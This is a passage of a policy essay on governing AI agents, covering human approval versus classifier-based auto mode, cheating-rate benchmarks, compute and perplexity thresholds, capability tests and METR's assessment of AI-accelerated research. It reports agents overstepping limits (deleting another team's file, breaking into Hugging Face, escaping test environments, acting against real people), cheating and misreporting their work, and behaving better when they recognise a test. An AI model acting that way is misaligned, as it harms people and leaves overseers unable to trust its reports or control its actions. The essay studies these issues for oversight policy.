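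Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943. That human review would have added so little is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a person approving each step.

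Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify changing its default setting. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than people at work. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people down but notes that the classifier still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

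One encouraging sign for human approval is that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of these rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention, as approvers are supposed to, when an agent asks rarely and the question matters.

### How often people let agents act unreviewed

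Users had been giving up step-by-step approval well before Anthropic changed the default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be true of many users, but by mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks completely bypassed, which lets the agent keep acting when nobody is watching.

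Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its models outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, so people supervised least where mistakes are presumably hardest to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether someone checked the work later.

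In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. For many users, another AI system now approves Claude's actions. This is close to the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues want, but it lacks the design meant to make theirs trustworthy.

### How often agents overstep their limits

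An approval rule also depends on the agent stopping where it is supposed to. Several organisations now measure how often agents fail to stop, usually by giving them a task they can finish faster by breaking a rule.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It allows comparisons between developers by giving the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

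| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that overstepping depends partly on how a company trains each model. A rule that allowed every agent the same autonomy would ignore the almost 80-fold difference between the first and last rows.

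However, a model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested could have a higher rate of misbehaviour in real work than in published tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative test in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in its instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1.

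Earlier in 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute found cheating in its tests of hacking ability, although it had not prompted any model to cheat. Its automated monitor can miss cases, so it treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models it tested broke the rules, and when the institute asked them about this afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. An overseer who relies on an agent's own account of its work would miss a lot of cheating.

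Tests like these tempt an agent to cheat, so 0.8% doesn't estimate the chance that an ordinary task goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These complaints can't provide that estimate either, because they are unverified and nobody knows how many uneventful tasks there were for each one.

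### The economic objection

Autonomy is much of what customers pay for. An agent that asks before every step saves its user little time, and the problem grows as agents improve. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) says human review "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. The company reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others, although the teams that adopted it first may have been more productive anyway.

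Competition puts careful organisations at a disadvantage. In their *Science* article, Bengio et al. feared that companies, governments and armed forces would have to cut back on expensive human checks or fall behind rivals that did. They feared that AI systems would then take over important roles without anyone deciding that they should.

Supporters of limits reply that only a small part of the work needs them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. If a person had to approve only those, an agent that took 500 actions a day would need approval about four times. Someone could read each request properly, and the agent could do everything else at full speed.

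Someone or something still has to recognise the four irreversible actions, and Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Mitchell and colleagues add that steps that look safe individually can be harmful in combination. In the payments example, a $5,000 threshold would not catch six payments of $4,900 to the same fraudster. Anthropic's estimate dates from early 2026, when about half of agents' actions were in software, where mistakes are often easy to undo. The share of irreversible actions will probably rise as agents move into medicine and finance.

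Some people most want AI to act on its own in high-stakes uses. An air-defence crew, for example, may have only seconds to respond to a missile, whereas a company loses little by waiting an hour for someone to approve a large payment. Limits confined to high-stakes uses would cause little disruption in most of the economy, but they would be hardest to maintain where a rival gains from acting faster than a person can decide.

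## The case for continuing to build

Opponents of halts and withheld releases mostly accept that AI can do serious harm, and many of them want rules. Their reasons for opposing a stop differ. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt. Others fear that an authoritarian state would take the lead, that people would die waiting for cures, or that a few companies and governments would control all the best models. People often make these arguments together, although the arguments conflict in places.

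### Slow spread, with defences where the harm happens

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument about slow spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to do so. They separate inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to adopt them, and reorganising workplaces and laws around them. Faster invention does little to speed up the reorganising. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity showed up in the productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines.

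Where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption is slower still. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying partly on the doctor's diagnosis.

On this view, governments should worry less about how fast companies develop models and more about how people use them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A model can't shorten a clinical trial by improving itself, for example. They also think that controlling AI doesn't require solving alignment and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their methods include narrow permissions,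 monitoring and actions that people can undo.

Narayanan and Kapoor would fight misuse mainly with defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so filters on the model can't be the main defence. Email scanning, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general approach resilience, meaning the capacity to take a shock and keep working. They want early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. Liability plays a smaller part in their plan, because it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

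They reject nonproliferation, their term for any policy that limits who can have powerful AI, including development licences and bans on open-weight models. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which one leak or one cheaper way to train a model can break.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thought that AI's unpredictable abilities justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that a measure is more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argued that a government needs a stronger justification for a more extraordinary measure, especially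 if a less restrictive one would work.

This is close to the courts' necessity question, with resilience as the milder measure. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and accept that restricting access to an advanced model may help for a short time.

### How the argument fared in 2026

The economic half has held up well. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan could cite average economic growth and an unemployment rate below 5% in the United States. In November, the economist Jason Furman (2026) still called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

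The safety half of the argument has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise mainly when AI is deployed, and that a system that broke rules to complete its task would fail its early tests and be redesigned. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that went wrong and spread across the early internet. The worm alarmed industry and government enough that they began preparing for deliberate attacks. The foundation thinks people should expect and even welcome incidents like it, which is sensible as long as the early accidents are small.

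Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test because people often give to charity willingly, so their exact prediction may survive. But their reasoning looks much weaker, since they thought trained people were already close to the best possible performance.

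Later evidence has also undercut their confidence that self-improvement is far off. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that this showed AI was helpful rather than "a great leap". METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is harder to explain that way, though it is still far from AI building its successors alone. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

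They had also hoped that markets would reward safety, as seemed to happen with self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. But a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example supports licensing the use of AI at least as much as it supports trusting the market. Investors have been more forgiving of OpenAI. In September, two months after the break-in, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

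Cybersecurity is the best test of resilience so far. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools, which anyone can download, have long found software flaws faster than any person could. Defenders benefited most because they had better access to their own systems. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, a surge that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which is encouraging because most of the new flaws have not led to attacks. But that still amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws, and the number doubles if the total doubles while the share stays the same.

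Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption creates a more serious problem for resilience. Defenders have to wait for organisations to change their habits, while attackers, as they concede, do not. They name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places with weak defences, and they say that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, a hospital that takes four years to replace its old software would be exposed for most of that time. They blame governments for not investing, and they are probably right, but their plan depends on governments becoming more competent, which may not happen.

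### Staying ahead of authoritarian states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the geopolitical argument at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, so his argument doesn't depend on how fast AI spreads through the economy. In his view, a democracy that stopped would hand that advantage to an authoritarian rival, but one with a lead of years rather than months could slow down at the most dangerous point.

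People who hold this view want to keep building at home while making it harder for rivals to catch up. They favour export controls on advanced chips, much better protection of model weights, and more data centres and power stations in democratic countries. Amodei has argued for a coalition of democracies along these lines since his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He can support delays as well as chip controls because he thinks a lead can be used to make time for safety work.

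This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that also binds its rival, if such a treaty could be enforced. A lead also does not by itself keep a country's own systems under control. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face and probed American government websites in 2026 came from an American company.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also unconvinced that countries must race. They argue that if a government lets companies use AI carelessly, most of the resulting accidents happen in that country, so it has little reason to be less careful than other countries. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about military power. They call American chip controls a "modest intervention" and doubt that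 the controls can stop criminals from getting dangerous abilities, since criminals can use open-weight models.

### Lives and wealth lost to delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in technology, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. Rhetoric aside, the concern is serious because regulators have a reason to be too cautious. The victims of a dangerous product they approve can be identified, but nobody knows who would have lived if they hadn't blocked a useful one.

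The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risks of superintelligence, gives a more careful version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die of something, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so they may have reason to accept a sizeable risk to get it sooner. This conclusion depends on considering only people who already exist. If future generations also count, extinction would be a far greater loss and there is less reason to hurry.

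Even Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His argument is therefore mainly against long halts, and it fits well with withholding some releases for a short time.

People who want to avoid delay would speed up approval of useful products and use AI in medicine and science as soon as it does more good than harm. But their case against delay depends on the benefits arriving quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think they won't. If hospitals take decades to reorganise around AI, a six-week delay in training the next model may barely change when patients benefit. A government would probably save more lives by helping hospitals use existing models, which stayed on sale throughout the development pauses of 2026, than by avoiding that delay.

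### Openness as a check on power

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that limiting AI to a few approved developers would make those developers too powerful. It would also create technical risks. When most applications rely on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Only those developers' employees could study the best models closely enough to do some kinds of safety research.

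The alternative is to spread both the technology and the authority over it. Governments would encourage open-weight models and competition between developers, and would divide oversight among several regulators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that if everyone has similar models, large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off small groups of criminals.

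A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly as models approached superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

The differences become clearer if each group has to decide what to do with the invented model that finds software flaws.

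| Main concern | Who should get the model | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adaptation | Defenders, including hospitals and schools | Fund security work, require incident reports |
| Authoritarian rivals | Companies and governments in allied countries | Control chip exports, guard the weights |
| Cost of delay | Everyone, once it does more good than harm | Approve useful products faster |
| Concentrated power | Anyone who wants to download it | Support open models and competing regulators |

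Publishing the weights would give the model to authoritarian states, which the second group wants to prevent. A government can continue to build for all four reasons, but it can't fully follow all the advice that comes with them.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has mostly let companies continue building AI and trusted them with safety. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term on the same day.

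The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
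3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Huang is a slightly unusual signatory, since Nvidia is best known for selling the chips that others use to train their models.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the accord mentions no consequences for companies that break it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. None of the four layers sets a capability threshold or requires a company to stop training or withhold a model.

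Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we can win safely". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text allows that the measures might one day become law, but *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

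The accord could improve safety inside the companies, particularly if board committees take their job seriously. But it falls short of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, even though they oppose most restrictions on development. They want companies to report incidents and disclose more so that everyone else can prepare, and a private audit helps nobody outside the company. People who fear concentrated power have another reason to dislike the accord, because six of the largest companies in the field will set standards together.

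### Harms that nobody can repair

Advocates of stopping reply that defences and liability work only for harms that people can survive and pay for. Lawsuits already fail to compensate victims fully when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Neither lawsuits nor resilience would help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate or to recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the matter. They would therefore fund efforts to reduce the uncertainty before imposing drastic restrictions.

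Astronomers could measure the asteroid YR4 from a safe distance, but the only conclusive way to learn whether people can control a far more capable AI system may be to build one, which advocates of a halt want to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that researchers will learn enough from weaker systems and that nobody will give a system much power before it has proved reliable. The second expectation looks optimistic after the events of 2026.

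They also reject the argument that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because nobody has a sound basis for the 10%. There are no similar past events on which to base an estimate, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism of the number, but a government that decides not to stop is also relying on a judgement, stated or not, about how likely disaster is.

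Their best reply is that governments relying on a halt may neglect other defences. If a cheaper training method then caused the halt to fail, dangerous models could do far more damage than they would have done in a prepared world. Barnett, who wants to keep a halt possible, also expects training to keep getting cheaper. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to fund resilience as well, although it doesn't follow that a halt would be useless.

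Kapoor and Narayanan warn that emergency powers over AI could become permanent. They recall how the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode shows how badly a government can misjudge a technology, but also that it can reverse a mistaken restriction. People would have a chance to reverse a halt on AI too, though it might be harder because a halt would need much more surveillance than the encryption rules did.

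## Can the danger be recognised in time?

Nearly everyone in this dispute, apart from people who want a halt now, would stop or restrict a model only if there were some sign of danger. They therefore need a trigger, an observation that would call for the response. The main candidates are the compute used to train a model, its results in tests of dangerous abilities, incidents in which AI systems have done harm, and the speed of AI research.

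| Trigger | When a reading is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Dangerous models that took little compute |
| Capability tests | During training and before release | Abilities that testers failed to draw out |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Dangers that give no small warning first |
| Speed of research | At any time, with access to a company's data | Which dangerous ability is coming |

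Training compute is the earliest trigger for a response, but also the least informative. A developer can estimate it before a run starts, but it is a poor predictor of what the model will do. An incident is much stronger evidence of danger, but by then somebody has been harmed.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers like to base thresholds on training compute because it is a single number that developers can plan for and inspectors can compare with the chips in a building. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶.

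In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). This made the higher threshold look badly placed. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Since Kaplan wrote "most", Anthropic may have used more for its largest models.

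SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, a category that excludes models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A large company that has trained even one model above that threshold must still publish a safety framework, so the law probably still applies to Anthropic. A company that always stayed below the threshold would not have to publish either document, however capable its models were. The European threshold is ten times lower and covers more models, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities are comparable.

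California could lower its threshold too, but it would have to do so repeatedly. A tenfold cut would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at the slowest rate Barnett cites, threefold a year, and about seven months at the fastest, sixtyfold a year. Each cut would also bring more harmless models and more companies above the threshold.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more pre-training brings more capability, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer.

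backslashN thinks Kaplan's figure is also bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller unmonitored ones might already be enough to train a dangerous model. This depends on where the agreement draws its line. A run of 10²⁶ operations is 100 times over the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so the treaty would still cover many of these models, whereas SB 53 does not.

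Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. It is a poor basis for refusing a training run or for assuming that a model below the threshold is safe.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants a measure that also reflects better algorithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position *i*, then over *N* tokens:

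perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. The logarithms add up to about −2.18, so the average is −0.73 and the perplexity is about 2.1. The model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the 0.73, which they call log-perplexity or pre-training loss, and lower values mean better predictions.

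OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A compute threshold could easily miss such an acceleration if better methods, rather than more compute, caused it. But OpenAI admits that the sample is small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

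Perplexity leaves out everything a model gains after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 for overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

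Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If the logarithms for a passage add up to −14, a model that splits the passage into 20 tokens scores 0.70 and one that splits it into 25 scores 0.56, although both predicted the whole passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

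*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it always picks correctly, and its perplexity is 1.96. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.40 once. It gets one question wrong, but its perplexity is much lower, at 1.11, because it was so confident about the rest.

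Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, so it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, preferably alongside limits on algorithmic research so that companies can't store up improvements and use them all when the limit is lifted.

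The largest gap is in knowing how perplexity relates to danger. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. A limit at that level could give people more time, but nobody could say in advance which danger it would be delaying.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

Dangerous-capability tests directly measure a model's ability to do harm or help people do it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind in which testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Only some of the novices have access to the model, and the testers measure how much more often that group succeeds. For cyberattacks, testers can give the model a target in a closed environment and see whether it breaks in.

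A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 20 succeed with it, the model helps. But if all 20 novices with the model fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1%. Even then, the novices might have asked the wrong questions, or a criminal might have better tools and more patience.

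There is a wide gap between showing that a model has an ability and ruling it out, so a company has to decide whether to apply safeguards only once the ability is proven or whenever it can't be ruled out. If the company waits for proof, it may act after the model has become dangerous. If it doesn't wait, it will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and may do so often as tests become less conclusive.

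On 7 August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it concluded that the model had them. A model qualifies as Critical if, for example, it can break into many well-protected systems through unknown flaws without human help.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that require a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. But a model may have come across known flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run on the target far more often than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

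Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could do serious damage if skilled people used it, but it fits the definition less clearly. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI does not say exactly how much the experts helped. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together, which seems sensible, but another company with the same results could have argued that its model fell just short of the definition.

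The finding also came late, because OpenAI suspected these abilities only after it had trained the model. The test could therefore justify tighter security, limits on autonomy or a delayed release, but it could not have prevented the model from being created. OpenAI restricted work on Astra at the first finding. If it had waited for the second, the model would have run under the old security for more than three further weeks.

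### Incidents as triggers

An incident can reveal a danger without a forecast, and it is hard to explain away. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks that summer. The company had deliberately lowered the agents' safeguards for the tests, so the escapes were not representative of ordinary use, but they were good evidence that its containment was too weak. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra when it explained why it had slowed down.

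An incident can also stop the testing that would reveal the next danger. Agents in a cyber test run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests while it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. AISI reported the incident in August and announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, probably during the pause.

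The usual argument for learning from incidents is that small ones come before large ones. That was true of the break-ins of 2026, and companies improved their security as a result. But a system capable of taking power may not cause smaller incidents first, and this is the case that most worries advocates of a halt. Rules should therefore be in place before incidents occur, though incidents are a good reason to tighten them.

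### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The speed of AI research could give earlier warning, because it may rise before any single model is dangerous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on its staff's work at the company from 12 August to 29 October, when they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

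METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

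METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if AI were not helping, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a regulator tracking only training compute would have missed it.

Public data alone can show that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but attributed it to reasoning models. Finding out how much of the work of AI development is being done by AI requires information from inside the companies.

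Readers can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern if the aim is to slow the race, but a government could still see the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests Congress should subpoena it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a view.

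The assessment made an earlier statement by Anthropic look too reassuring. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but conceded that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was accurate but not very informative.

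In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on AI research, partly because the company had relied on a weak survey of how people used the model.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company can meet through either observed or expected progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

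Only a trigger based on expectations can reliably come before the danger, so this is a sensible way to write one. It also avoids disputes over small differences in measurement. But outsiders would find it difficult to check what a company expects, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could lower its forecast.

Even a reliable figure for research speed would not identify a dangerous model, but it could justify a waiting period or more frequent tests. If a company tests every six months and its research speed doubles, it will make as much progress between tests as it used to make in a year.

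### Models that recognise a test

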